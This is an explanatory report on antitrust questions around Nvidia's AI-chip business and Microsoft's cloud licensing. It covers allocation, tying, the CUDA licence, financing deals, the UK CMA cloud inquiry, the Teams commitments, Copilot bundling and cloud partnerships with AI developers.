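The closest American precedent is *Lorain Journal v. United States*, a 1951 case about an Ohio newspaper that reached 99% of the families in its town. When a radio station opened nearby, the paper refused advertising from any business that also advertised on the station. The Supreme Court held that this was an attempt to monopolize, even though a newspaper may normally choose its advertisers. A chip maker that delayed shipments to customers because they had bought from AMD would be doing something very similar.

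A plaintiff would have to prove that Nvidia made a customer wait because the customer also bought from rivals. When chips are scarce, some customers have to wait anyway, and Nvidia can attribute a delay to the date of an order, a customer's credit or an unfinished data centre. The best evidence would be Nvidia's allocation records, compared across otherwise similar customers who did and did not buy from rivals. Messages like those between Intel and Dell would also help. Customers' fears alone would not be enough, since a customer may fear a punishment that Nvidia never threatened.

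Scarcity also makes the harm to rivals harder to prove. If Nvidia sells every chip it can make, it can favour one customer only by disappointing another, who may then buy from AMD. Favouritism would hurt rivals more if it kept the largest buyers loyal, because a new chip maker needs a few very large orders to pay for its next design and attract programmers. At an OECD roundtable on AI infrastructure, participants raised delayed access to inputs and unequal access to new technology as general concerns, but did not accuse Nvidia of either.

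### Chips and networking gear together

Nvidia's networking business has grown greatly since it bought Mellanox, with sales of $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025. The Information, a technology news site, reported in August 2024 that the Justice Department was looking into whether Nvidia charged customers more for networking gear if they also wanted AI chips from AMD or Intel. The European questions concerned a tie in the other direction, requiring customers to take networking gear to get Nvidia's chips.

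Nvidia has said that it supports open industry standards and that customers can use its products in many different systems. Whether that is true depends partly on the network. Inside a rack, Nvidia links its chips with its own technology, NVLink, which customers can hardly buy separately. Between racks, many customers use Ethernet equipment from companies such as Arista and Cisco. A plaintiff would therefore find it much easier to show two separate products if it challenged the sale of switches that connect racks.

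If Nvidia refused to sell chips without switches, the ordinary tying test would apply. A plaintiff would argue for the per se rule, because the appeals court in Microsoft relaxed that rule only for platform software. Section 3 of the Clayton Act could also apply, because chips and switches are both goods.

In *Cascade Health Solutions v. PeaceHealth*, a 2008 case about hospitals, the Ninth Circuit adopted a test for discounts given to customers who buy two products together. The test subtracts the whole discount from the price of the product that faces competition. If the resulting price is below the seller's cost of producing that product, the discount may be unlawful. The test resembles the European calculation in the Intel case, but it applies to a discount on two products instead of one.

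Suppose, again with invented figures, that a customer buying separately would pay $100 million for chips and $20 million for networking gear, which costs Nvidia $10 million to make.

| Discount for buying both | Total discount | Networking price after the whole discount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6 million | $14 million | Above cost, so probably lawful |
| 8% | $9.6 million | $10.4 million | Just above cost |
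| 10% | $12 million | $8 million | Below cost, so possibly unlawful |

Customers spend so much more on chips than on networking that a networking rival may be unable to match even a modest discount on the chips. But the test also protects Nvidia, which earns high margins on both products and can therefore discount heavily before the adjusted price falls below cost. A plaintiff would still have to prove that Nvidia has market power in chips and that competition in networking was harmed.

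The allegation in The Information's report is more damaging if true. Charging customers more for networking because they buy AMD's chips penalizes them for dealing with a rival rather than rewarding them for buying more from Nvidia.

### Server makers and clouds that use rival chips

The most specific dispute to become public was with Microsoft. The Information reported in 2024 that Nvidia had pressed Microsoft to buy server racks of Nvidia's design for its new Blackwell chips. Microsoft's own racks had slightly different dimensions, and Microsoft worried that adopting Nvidia's would make it harder to switch between Nvidia's chips and others. Nvidia had a plausible technical reason for its request, since these chips need special cooling and cabling, but it gave way. The outcome shows how much bargaining power the largest cloud companies have, and a smaller server maker might have accepted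 Nvidia's design.

Nvidia has tried something like exclusivity before, with gaming hardware. In March 2018 the hardware site HardOCP reported on the GeForce Partner Program, which gave PC and graphics card makers marketing help and early access to technology. To join, they had to reserve their gaming brand for Nvidia's chips, so a company that used one brand for both Nvidia and AMD cards would have had to sell its AMD cards under another name. Some manufacturers feared they would get fewer chips if they stayed out. Nvidia said the programme only made clear to gamers what they were buying and that partners could still sell anyone's products. It cancelled the programme that May, and no authority ruled on it.

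The public evidence on AI chips consists mainly of reports about what officials are asking. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that officials were concerned that Nvidia penalised buyers who did not use its chips exclusively. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* also mentioned concerns about pressure on customers. Nvidia replied in 2024 that it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever suits them best.

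If Nvidia applied pressure, the lack of a contract would not be a defense. The appeals court's rulings on Microsoft's threats to Intel support this, as does *United States v. Dentsply*, a 2005 decision by another federal appeals court. Dentsply sold 75% to 80% of the artificial teeth used by American dental laboratories, and it told its dealers that they could not start carrying a rival's teeth. The dealers bought one order at a time and could leave whenever they liked, but none would give up the leading brand to carry a small one. The court held that the policy violated section 2 because it kept rivals from selling through the dealers, which were the best way to reach laboratories.

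Most server makers are in a similar position, since Nvidia could easily do without any one of them but few could do without Nvidia. However, Dentsply's dealers did not carry the rival teeth, whereas Dell, Supermicro and other large server makers openly sell machines with AMD's AI chips. To win, a plaintiff would need to show that pressure from Nvidia kept those machines out of particular markets, delayed them or made them more expensive, as the Commission did with Intel's payments to HP, Acer and Lenovo.

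### What the CUDA licence forbids

Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2006 to let programmers use its graphics chips for general calculations. It consists of a programming language, a compiler and a large collection of ready-made routines. Fortune (2026) calls it the industry's de facto standard. CUDA is free, but it produces programs only for Nvidia's chips. Existing CUDA programs therefore help protect Nvidia's chips from competition, much as Windows programs protected Windows in the 1990s.

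A developer who wants to leave Nvidia has two main options. She can convert her source code with a tool such as AMD's HIP and recompile it for AMD's chips. This takes work, especially if the code depends on Nvidia's routines or if engineers have tuned it for a particular chip. Or she can use a translation layer, which converts the compiled program's instructions as the program runs, so the source code doesn't have to change.

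Nvidia's licence forbids users from reverse engineering the output of its CUDA tools to translate it for another company's hardware. It does not forbid them from converting and recompiling their own source code. The restriction had been on Nvidia's website since 2021 but drew wide attention only in early 2024, when programmers noticed it in the files that came with the software.

The appeals court in the Microsoft case let Microsoft, a monopolist, make its own version of Java incompatible with Sun's, which helps Nvidia. But a clause that bars customers from using a rival's translator restricts those customers, as did the conduct Judge Brinkema condemned in the advertising case against Google. Nvidia could answer that it is protecting years of investment in its compiler and routines, and that it cannot guarantee the results of translated programs. It says it has spent more than $76.7 billion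 on research since its founding.

The larger difficulty for a plaintiff is causation. The best-known translation layer, ZLUDA, began as one programmer's project for Intel's chips. AMD paid for a version for its own chips, then stopped, and in 2024 its lawyers had the published code withdrawn. AMD itself therefore held back a project that was making CUDA programs easier to run on its hardware, though Nvidia's clause may have influenced that decision. Many AI developers also never write CUDA code directly, and instead use PyTorch, a free set of tools that can produce programs for several makers' chips.

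A plaintiff would have to show that translation would have moved a significant amount of work to rival chips, and that the clause prevented it. The case might be a little easier in Europe. EU copyright law voids any contract term that forbids decompiling a program when decompiling is essential to make another program work with it, though it is uncertain whether this protects software that translates programs to run on rival chips. The Commission also ordered Microsoft to disclose its server interfaces in 2004. No US court has imposed that remedy on a chip maker's programming software.

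### The AI Compute Partnership

Neoclouds have to borrow heavily to buy chips, and lenders worry that nobody will rent the chips. In July 2026 Nvidia introduced the AI Compute Partnership, a programme in which it promised to rent any capacity that a participating cloud could not sell. In return, Nvidia took a share of the revenue from that cloud's Nvidia chips, on top of the price of the chips. The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026) names Sharon AI and Firmus Technologies as participants.

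In an example with invented figures, a neocloud borrows $1 billion to buy chips, and Nvidia's promise lowers its interest rate from 12% to 8%, saving it $40 million a year. The chips bring in $400 million a year, of which Nvidia takes 5%, or $20 million. The programme therefore leaves the neocloud $20 million a year better off.

On these terms alone, the programme looks different from Microsoft's per-processor licence. An OEM paid Microsoft even for a machine with a rival's operating system, but a neocloud owes Nvidia nothing for its AMD chips. The credit support is more like a discount on Nvidia's chips, and AMD can offer something similar. The Information reported in February 2026 that AMD had agreed to back a $300 million loan for the cloud company Crusoe. Such a discount becomes a problem mainly if the customer loses it by buying from a rival, and there are no reports that Nvidia imposed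 that condition.

The trouble arose because Nvidia also told some customers that they could rent out the chips only to users it had approved, according to Wall Street Journal and Reuters reports summarised by The American Bazaar. It also signalled that it would prefer capacity to go to several small AI firms rather than one large one. Some cloud providers objected that they should choose their own customers. Nvidia's employees worried about how much control the company would have, and about attracting antitrust investigators. In August, less than two months after the launch, Nvidia paused some of the deals.

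A spokesperson said the new business model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand." Nvidia could also change the terms or move them into another programme. It had just told investors that the programme could eventually bring in billions of dollars.

Nvidia had a good commercial reason to care who rented the chips. It had promised to pay for any capacity the neocloud could not sell, so relying on one large tenant was riskier than having ten small ones. If the large tenant left, Nvidia could have to pay for all the capacity. Spreading capacity across more tenants could also help start-ups that would otherwise struggle to get any.

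But the same term would have let Nvidia decide which AI developers could get computing power from these clouds. Some large developers use or design rival chips, and Nvidia could have refused to approve them or made approval depend on how much they bought from it, though no one has reported that it did. Nvidia would also have learned what each customer was renting from these clouds.

American courts judge such limits on resale under the rule of reason. In *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania*, a 1977 case about a television maker that restricted where its dealers could sell, the Supreme Court held that such restrictions can strengthen competition between brands even if they weaken it between dealers. Nvidia would rely on that argument, but Sylvania had only a few per cent of its market, while Nvidia has about 90% and so faces less competition from other brands.

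A plaintiff would still have to show how much competition the approval term could have affected. Five large companies owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so the world's neoclouds together had less than 29%. That is below the usual threshold for exclusive dealing. A plaintiff could fairly argue, however, that the chips Google and Amazon build for themselves were never open to other sellers and should not count toward the total.

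The French trade publication LeMagIT suggested in *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) that the financing schemes exposed Nvidia to an antitrust suit. The approval term is the most likely target, and Nvidia reduced the risk by pausing deals early. An authority could still request the contracts Nvidia had already signed and what its employees wrote about them.

### Stakes in customers and guarantees for them

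The partnership is a small part of what Nvidia does to help its customers pay. In August 2026 it guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments for data centres, more than Nvidia's own revenue in the previous quarter. According to Hudson Labs, a financial research firm drawing on Nvidia's accounts, the 20-year guarantees cover 4.25 gigawatts of computing at a campus that SB Energy is developing, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts there, and has given AI cloud companies $3.5 billion in guarantees for land, power and buildings. It separately helped arrange $500 billion in financing for its customers from large American financial institutions.

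Nvidia owns shares in several of the same companies. It agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and in February 2026 to invest $30 billion in OpenAI. It also owns shares in CoreWeave, and promised in 2025 to buy up to $6.3 billion of the capacity that CoreWeave could not sell by 2032.

Antitrust law is concerned with whether a supplier's money in deals like these makes the customer stop considering other suppliers. Investors worry that the deals are circular, with Nvidia's money coming back to it as chip sales and making demand look stronger than it is, but that is a question for accountants and securities regulators.

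The Supreme Court dealt with this in 1957, in a case about the chemical company du Pont, which owned 23% of General Motors and supplied about two-thirds of its paint and other finishes. Du Pont argued that it had won the business on quality and service, but the Court held that the shareholding broke section 7 of the Clayton Act because it had helped du Pont become the main supplier and threatened to shut competitors out of the largest carmaker's business. The decision came about 40 years after du Pont bought the shares, so a supplier cannot assume that a stake is safe just because nobody objected when it was bought.

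Nvidia's position is better than du Pont's because its $30 billion bought only about 4% of OpenAI, and OpenAI has also agreed to buy AMD's chips and can take a stake of up to 10% in AMD. Section 7 would also not directly cover a guarantee, because it is not an acquisition of shares or assets. But a guarantee for 20 years of rent may give Nvidia more influence than a 4% shareholding does. A plaintiff would need to see the contract to know whether OpenAI has to fill those buildings with Nvidia's chips. The OECD says that authorities may need to intervene in AI infrastructure deals with terms that could shut out rivals, such as exclusivity.

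### How strong is the merit defence?

Nvidia's general answer to all of this is that it sells the best product. Its sales show that customers want it. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, 106% more than a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $89.0 billion of that, about 13 times AMD's latest quarterly data-centre revenue, which includes ordinary server processors. Nvidia expected a gross margin of 74% in the following quarter, which means that making products it sells for $100 would cost it about $26.

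A margin that high gives every large customer a reason to look for something cheaper, and many have. Fortune reported that in February 2026 Meta agreed to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips from AMD, days after committing to millions of Nvidia's. The agreement lets Meta take a stake of up to 10% in AMD, much like AMD's deal with OpenAI. Anthropic said in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's chips, and it also trains models on Amazon's. So Nvidia has not been able to stop well-informed buyers from mixing suppliers.

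This evidence is strong for the largest companies but weaker for everyone else. Meta can pay engineers to adapt its software to AMD's chips, and Google can design its own chip, but a hospital, a university or a small neocloud usually can't do either. If Nvidia's terms harm anyone, they probably harm these smaller buyers, and a plaintiff might do well to define a market around them. Nvidia would reply that smaller buyers also benefit when large customers improve the free software for rival chips, and that they can rent Google's and Amazon's chips by the hour.

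Nvidia may have market power even though its rivals are succeeding. It has kept roughly 90% of the accelerator market while more than doubling its sales in a year, so its competitors have grown without taking much of its share, at least if chips that companies build for themselves are excluded. In a May 2026 statement, Nvidia described itself as "the only platform that runs in every cloud". Huang meant this as praise, but a plaintiff could cite it as evidence that clouds cannot do without Nvidia.

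The OECD sees real competition among AI models, where prices have fallen and the leading model has changed repeatedly, but it thinks the risks in chips and cloud services are likely to grow. In a paper Bologa cites, the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton argue that market power in AI does double harm, because it raises the price of AI while the workers AI displaces earn less.

None of this would decide a case against Nvidia. The judges in the Microsoft case accepted that Windows might have won its position by being better, but still ruled that most of what Microsoft did to keep that position was illegal. Nvidia's market share and margins are not violations by themselves. But if Nvidia delayed a customer's order because the customer bought from AMD, the quality of its chips would be no defence.

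### AI policy and the American case

The US government wants American companies to lead in AI, and Nvidia is the most valuable of them. In July 2025 the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to direct officials to review FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to ensure they did not rest on theories that "unduly burden AI innovation." The instruction does not cover the inquiry into Nvidia's conduct, which the Justice Department handles, but the department's leaders also answer to the president.

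The government has a financial interest too. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from certain chips sold to China, and that December President Trump announced that a more powerful chip could be sold there in exchange for 25%. The sums may be small, since Nvidia assumed no revenue from AI chips in China in its August 2026 forecast. But it is unusual for a company to agree to share revenue with a government that is investigating it.

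After Huang resigned, the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. As members of the minority, they could not issue subpoenas on their own. The inquiry concerns the administration's conduct, so it would affect the antitrust case only if investigators found evidence that officials had interfered in that case.

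So far, enforcement has continued. The Justice Department kept its investigation open through the change of administration and began asking about Hugging Face. Bologa notes that the FTC is reportedly investigating whether Arm is abusing its control of processor designs as it starts selling its own data-centre chips. Gail Slater, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division earlier in Trump's term, has since written that AI could trigger "nearly every classic antitrust issue."

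If a court ruled against Nvidia, it would probably order the company to stop penalising customers who buy elsewhere. The argument for leaving Nvidia alone, that weakening it would help China, is a poor one against such an order, because the companies that would gain most are AMD, Broadcom, Google and Amazon, all of them American. The argument has more force against a demand to open up CUDA, because Chinese chip makers could use anything Nvidia had to publish.

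American policy also does not bind the French authority or the European Commission, and it cannot stop a private suit for triple damages. But a cloud company that thought it had overpaid would have to sue a supplier it still depends on for chips.

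## Microsoft licences and the large clouds, 2019 to 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google compete with Microsoft's cloud, Azure, but many of their customers want to run Microsoft software on the machines they rent. The main products are Windows Server, an operating system for servers, and SQL Server, a database program. Microsoft therefore sets part of its rivals' costs. Competitors accuse it of using its licence terms to make the same software more expensive on their clouds than on Azure.

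### How the licence terms work

When companies began moving to the cloud, many already owned Windows Server licences for machines in their own buildings. In October 2019 Microsoft named four "listed providers" (Alibaba, Amazon, Google and itself) and stopped customers from using newly bought Windows Server licences on dedicated machines rented from those providers. Azure has an exception, the Azure Hybrid Benefit, which lets a customer with a licence and a current support subscription use Windows Server there without paying for another licence.

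A customer who prefers AWS or Google has to pay for the software again through the cloud company. AWS and Google pay Microsoft based on how much Windows Server their customers use, and they pass on at least part of that cost. Microsoft's defence, set out in the CMA's *Licensing practices*, is that its list includes Microsoft itself and that it also charges Azure customers for Windows Server, so it is in the same position as its rivals. However, Microsoft does not pay a licence fee to another company, as AWS and Google do.

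Microsoft's licensing terms differ by product. Customers can take their SQL Server licences to AWS and Google, so the dispute over SQL Server is about customers who rent the software as they use it. The terms for Office matter mainly to companies that run their employees' desktops in the cloud. One customer told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that it could now use Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Office, on AWS, but that Azure was still cheaper.

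Microsoft relaxed its rules for smaller cloud companies in 2022 and says its software now costs their customers the same as on Azure. Since then, the pricing dispute has mainly concerned AWS and Google.

### A worked example

The CMA's *Appendix T*, part of a UK inquiry into cloud services, compares what AWS and Google pay Microsoft with what Azure customers pay. The CMA redacted the actual differences. In its hypothetical example, AWS and Google pay 1,000% more for Windows Server than Azure customers with the Hybrid Benefit, and the same as those without it.

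If the support subscription works out at £1 an hour for a customer with the benefit, everyone else pays £11 an hour. The CMA found that customers with the benefit used it for 50–60% of their Windows Server hours, so this example assumes they use it for 55 hours out of every 100.

| Hours of Windows Server | Azure customer pays | AWS or Google would pay Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 55 with the benefit | £55 | £605 |
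| 45 without it | £495 | £495 |
| Total | £550 | £1,100 |

The rival pays Microsoft twice what the customer would pay on Azure, and it must also pay for the machine. It can charge the customer more or accept a lower profit.

The CMA also calculated what licences for Azure's UK customers would have cost Microsoft in 2024 at the prices it charges AWS. For customers who spent $1 million to $5 million a year, Windows Server licences would have cost 50–60% of their spending on the virtual machines that ran it, but only 5–10% of their total spending on Azure.

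Microsoft preferred the broader comparison, arguing that customers look at the cost of a whole project, that AWS and Google can offer any discounts they like, and that each spends less than 5% of its cloud revenue on these licences. The CMA thought most customers decide somewhere between the two extremes. The 5% figure is also weak evidence that the licence terms do little harm, because AWS and Google would spend little on Microsoft licences if the terms kept heavy users of Microsoft software on Azure.

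### The European complaints

CISPE, a trade group of European cloud companies funded by its members, including AWS, complained to the European Commission in 2022. In *Unfair Software Licensing Practices*, a study for CISPE, Jenny (2023) estimated that having to buy Office licences again cost European customers €560 million in the first year, and that SQL Server users on other clouds may have overpaid by up to €1 billion. Jenny is a respected competition economist, but the figures come from one side of a dispute, and the Commission never ruled on them.

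CISPE settled with Microsoft in July 2024 and withdrew its complaint. Microsoft agreed to develop a version of its cloud software that CISPE's members could run in their own data centres, with features it had reserved for Azure. It also reportedly paid about €20 million towards CISPE's costs. The settlement excluded Google, Alibaba and AWS, even though AWS was a CISPE member. Bloomberg reported that Google had offered CISPE a package worth about €470 million to keep the complaint going.

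Microsoft did not deliver the promised software on time, and the two sides revised the settlement in mid-2025. Other industry groups criticised the settlement, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft to face UK competition probe over business software practices*. The settlement may have helped smaller cloud providers, but it left the terms for Microsoft's two largest competitors unchanged.

Google filed its own complaint in September 2024, alleging that customers had to pay up to five times as much to run Windows Server on a rival cloud as on Azure. Microsoft replied that it had already settled the matter with European cloud companies. Google withdrew the complaint in November 2025, shortly after the Commission opened a broader investigation of cloud services, so the Commission never decided whether the allegation was true.

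### Office without Teams

Another European case concerned Teams, Microsoft's program for workplace chat and video meetings. The rival chat company Slack complained in 2020 that Microsoft was tying Teams to Office. In June 2024 the Commission reached a preliminary view that the tie had broken Article 102 since at least April 2019. Microsoft had begun selling some packages without Teams by 2024, but the Commission did not think that was enough.

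In September 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Microsoft and closed the case without a finding of infringement or a fine. Microsoft has to sell its Office packages without Teams for €1 to €8 less per user per month than the full versions, depending on the package. It also has to let rival programs work with Office and let customers move their messages out of Teams. Most of the commitments last seven years, but those on compatibility and moving data last ten.

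The price difference addresses the main weakness of the 2004 remedy, under which Microsoft sold a version of Windows without its media player for the same price as the full one. A company with 1,000 employees that gives up Teams has €96,000 a year to spend on a competing program if the difference is €8 per employee per month, but only €12,000 if it is €1. The remedy therefore helps rivals much more when the difference is large, though a competitor that charges more than the saving still has to persuade customers that its product is worth the extra.

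### What the UK cloud inquiry found

The CMA published the results of a long market investigation into cloud services in July 2025. In a market investigation, the authority examines whether something about a market harms competition, and it can find harm without deciding that any company broke the law. It did not decide that Amazon or Microsoft had broken the law.

The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) gives these shares for the UK and the European Economic Area combined in 2024:

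| Provider | Basic computing, storage and networking | Tools for building and running applications |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| AWS | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

The CMA also found that both leading companies had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. It concluded that each company had significant market power.

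One reason customers stay with a cloud provider is egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out. In a hypothetical example, a company that stores 500,000 gigabytes with a provider charging £0.05 per gigabyte would pay £25,000 to leave. If a competitor would save it £15,000 a year, the company would need 20 months to recover the fee, and longer to recover the cost of adapting its software. The CMA found that egress fees were highest, as a share of total spending, for small customers and for those with a lot of stored data. Differences between the clouds' features also make moving harder.

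The CMA found that Microsoft had significant market power in several software products and that its licensing terms made AWS and Google weaker competitors. Some Azure customers paid Microsoft less for its software than AWS and Google did. Customers also used certain products far more on Azure than on the other two clouds. The difference was so large that the CMA thought the licensing terms must have played some part, though familiarity with Microsoft might also explain some of it.

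It rejected complaints about discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount, finding that the discounts did not harm competition in their current form because rivals could profitably match them. It concluded much the same about the free credits that large clouds give new customers, though it thought these could become harmful if they grew. AI had not yet changed competition between clouds much, because few customers chose a cloud for its AI services.

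The CMA's figure of £500 million a year in harm, often mentioned in press reports, was only an illustration. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on these cloud services in 2024. If prices were 5% higher than in a competitive market, a percentage the CMA did not measure, the same services would have cost £10.5 billion ÷ 1.05 = £10 billion in that market, or £500 million less.

Microsoft and AWS both criticised the findings, according to IT Pro's *‘Misses the mark’*. Microsoft had already argued that AWS and Google could compete profitably for its software customers even on worst-case assumptions, and that the CMA had no representative evidence of harm to customers. The second objection has some force, because the CMA inferred harm from prices, usage and profit margins rather than from a sample of customers who had paid too much. The first is weaker, because AWS and Google can make a profit and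 still compete less strongly than they would on equal terms.

### From cloud services to business software

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and AWS strategic market status in cloud services. This status lets the CMA impose conduct rules on a powerful digital company without first proving that the company broke competition law. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking those rules.

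The CMA's board chose a different course, and in March 2026 the CMA announced that Microsoft and Amazon would take voluntary steps on egress fees and on making their clouds work together, and that it would investigate Microsoft's business software instead. In October the CMA said the companies could do more, and on 19 November it asked cloud developers for evidence about two technical obstacles, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). One is the systems that control who can log in to what, and the other is Kubernetes, a program for running applications across many machines.

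Starting with software makes sense if customers choose Azure because they already use Microsoft products. It does less for AWS customers who face high switching costs, since AWS has no comparable business software. Any improvement for them depends on Amazon's promises unless the CMA opens another case.

On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. The proposal covers PC and server operating systems, databases, security software, and productivity software such as Office (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). The CMA thinks Microsoft's strength comes from obstacles to switching, including its commercial terms and how well its products work together.

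Azure is not on the list, but the CMA could regulate the terms for using the listed software on other clouds. Its plan for possible further work includes cloud licensing, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). A rule that let customers use their Windows Server licences on any cloud would remove much of the price gap in the worked example.

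Microsoft opposed a designation in June, soon after the case began. It argued that it faces strong competition in all five areas, including from Google's office software, and that many organisations combine products from different suppliers. It therefore objected to treating the five areas as one system. The CMA must make its final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

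### Copilot as a bundle and as a price rise

Microsoft has built its AI assistant, Copilot, into Office and Windows. When the CMA opened the software case, its *Investigation Notice* left undecided how far a designation should cover Copilot. The CMA has since said it will look at whether customers can freely choose AI tools and whether other AI companies can compete with Copilot on equal terms.

The concern about Copilot resembles the one about Internet Explorer. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) complained to the CMA that many Microsoft 365 licences include Copilot Chat, a basic version of the assistant, at no extra charge. It cited the research firm Gartner's estimate that Microsoft 365 has 77% of the market for online office software used by companies. A rival has to persuade those companies to pay for an assistant when their employees already have one at no extra charge. The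 rival's assistant may also need access to the same emails and documents to be as useful, and Microsoft controls that access.

The complainant has an interest in the outcome, and the bundle has clear benefits. An assistant that can work directly in a spreadsheet saves time, and companies get it without another contract. Microsoft also offers Anthropic's models in some Copilot products, so a developer whose own assistant loses to Copilot can still sell its model through Microsoft. The CMA will need evidence that companies would choose other assistants if Microsoft priced Copilot separately or gave competitors the same access.

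In July 2026 the UK's CMA began a separate investigation into whether Microsoft had misled Microsoft 365 subscribers when it added Copilot and raised the price (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). The authority is asking whether Microsoft obscured a cheaper "Classic" plan without Copilot. Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025 over similar conduct, after the annual price of a personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159. Microsoft apologised to Australian subscribers and offered refunds.

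Under consumer law, the CMA has to show that customers did not get the information they needed, but it does not have to prove that Microsoft has market power or that any rival lost sales. A finding in the consumer case would therefore do little to support the competition case, because Microsoft could mislead subscribers without affecting competitors. It could also shut out competing assistants with a bundle that it explained clearly.

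### The American and EU investigations

The FTC opened an investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, under President Biden. According to Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*, it covers licensing terms and whether Microsoft locks in users by tying its office software to its cloud. The investigation continued under the next administration. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the FTC had sent formal demands for information to several of Microsoft's competitors and was asking about AI as well as cloud computing and software.

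The FTC would have a harder task than the CMA. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine*, a 2009 case about internet lines, the Supreme Court held that a company can charge its competitors a high wholesale price and its own customers a low retail one without violating section 2, provided it has no duty to supply those competitors and its retail price is not predatory. Microsoft could use that ruling to defend what it charges AWS and Google. EU courts, by contrast, treat such a price squeeze as a possible abuse in its own right.

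A better American case would focus on Microsoft's customers. Microsoft limits where companies that have already paid for Windows Server may run it, which is a restriction on its own buyers rather than a refusal to help a competitor. Judge Brinkema accepted a similar distinction in the Google advertising software case. Microsoft would reply that a software owner may decide which rights it sells, and that a lower price for use on Azure is simply a discount.

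The European Commission is considering regulation rather than a fine. In November 2025 it opened three investigations under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that imposes fixed rules on very large platforms, called gatekeepers. Two cover whether to make AWS and Azure gatekeepers even though they do not meet the law's usual numerical thresholds, which don't suit services sold to businesses. The Commission aimed to finish these in about a year. The third, expected to take about 18 months, covers whether the act's rules suit cloud services.

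Another EU law, the Data Act, will ban fees for switching cloud providers, including egress fees, from January 2027. That will remove one of the obstacles the CMA found, at least for customers in the EU, without any authority having to prove that a cloud company is dominant.

### Partnerships with AI developers

The large clouds also compete to supply AI developers and have invested in several of them. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The report was based on documents the agency had ordered the companies to provide. The investments totalled more than $20 billion, of which Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI. The staff described possible risks to competition but did not find that anyone had broken the law.

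**Spending commitments.** The developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. Hypothetically, if a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer promises to spend $3 billion of it on that company's machines, other clouds can compete for only the remaining $1 billion. Nvidia's support for neoclouds similarly helps them pay for Nvidia's products.

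Some terms limited the developers' ability to use other clouds or sell through them. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for years. The staff worried that developers would find it expensive to switch providers because of such terms and the work of adapting software to one company's chips.

The cloud companies received shares or similar financial interests in the AI developers, part of the developers' revenue in some cases, and rights to be consulted on certain decisions, but not outright control. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board for several months, but gave up the seat in July 2024 while regulators were examining the partnership.

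Engineers from the partners worked together, and the cloud companies got access to some of the developers' models, technical information and financial results. All three cloud companies also build their own AI models, so they could learn about a competitor's plans. The staff was also concerned that the partnerships could leave other developers with too few chips and engineers.

Under these terms, the developers got discounted computing and enough money to train models they could not otherwise have afforded, and Anthropic could use competition between its two investors to seek better terms. The risk is greatest when a developer depends on one cloud that also sells a competing model. Britain's CMA reviewed the same three partnerships under merger law and decided that it could not investigate any of them further. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but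 did not control its commercial policy.

### How Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms

Microsoft began giving up its exclusive rights in January 2025, a few days after the FTC report. It let OpenAI get new computing capacity from other suppliers but kept the right to match their offers first. That June the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive conduct while the two companies negotiated OpenAI's restructuring.

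The restructuring deal of October 2025 gave Microsoft a stake of about 27% in OpenAI and rights to its technology until 2032. Microsoft gave up its right to match other suppliers' offers, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Azure remained the only cloud through which OpenAI could sell access to its models for use in other companies' software. Days later, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS.

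In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI removed the remaining sales restriction, so OpenAI can now offer all its products on any cloud. Microsoft kept its licence, but the licence is no longer exclusive. New OpenAI products still normally appear on Azure first.

OpenAI's need for more computing than Microsoft was willing to supply probably did more to end the exclusivity than the FTC did, though the threat of a complaint may have helped OpenAI in the negotiations. The $250 billion commitment is now the main thing keeping OpenAI's business on Azure. It is a fixed amount rather than a share of OpenAI's purchases, so OpenAI pays no penalty for buying extra capacity elsewhere, but rival clouds cannot win any of the $250 billion even with better offers.
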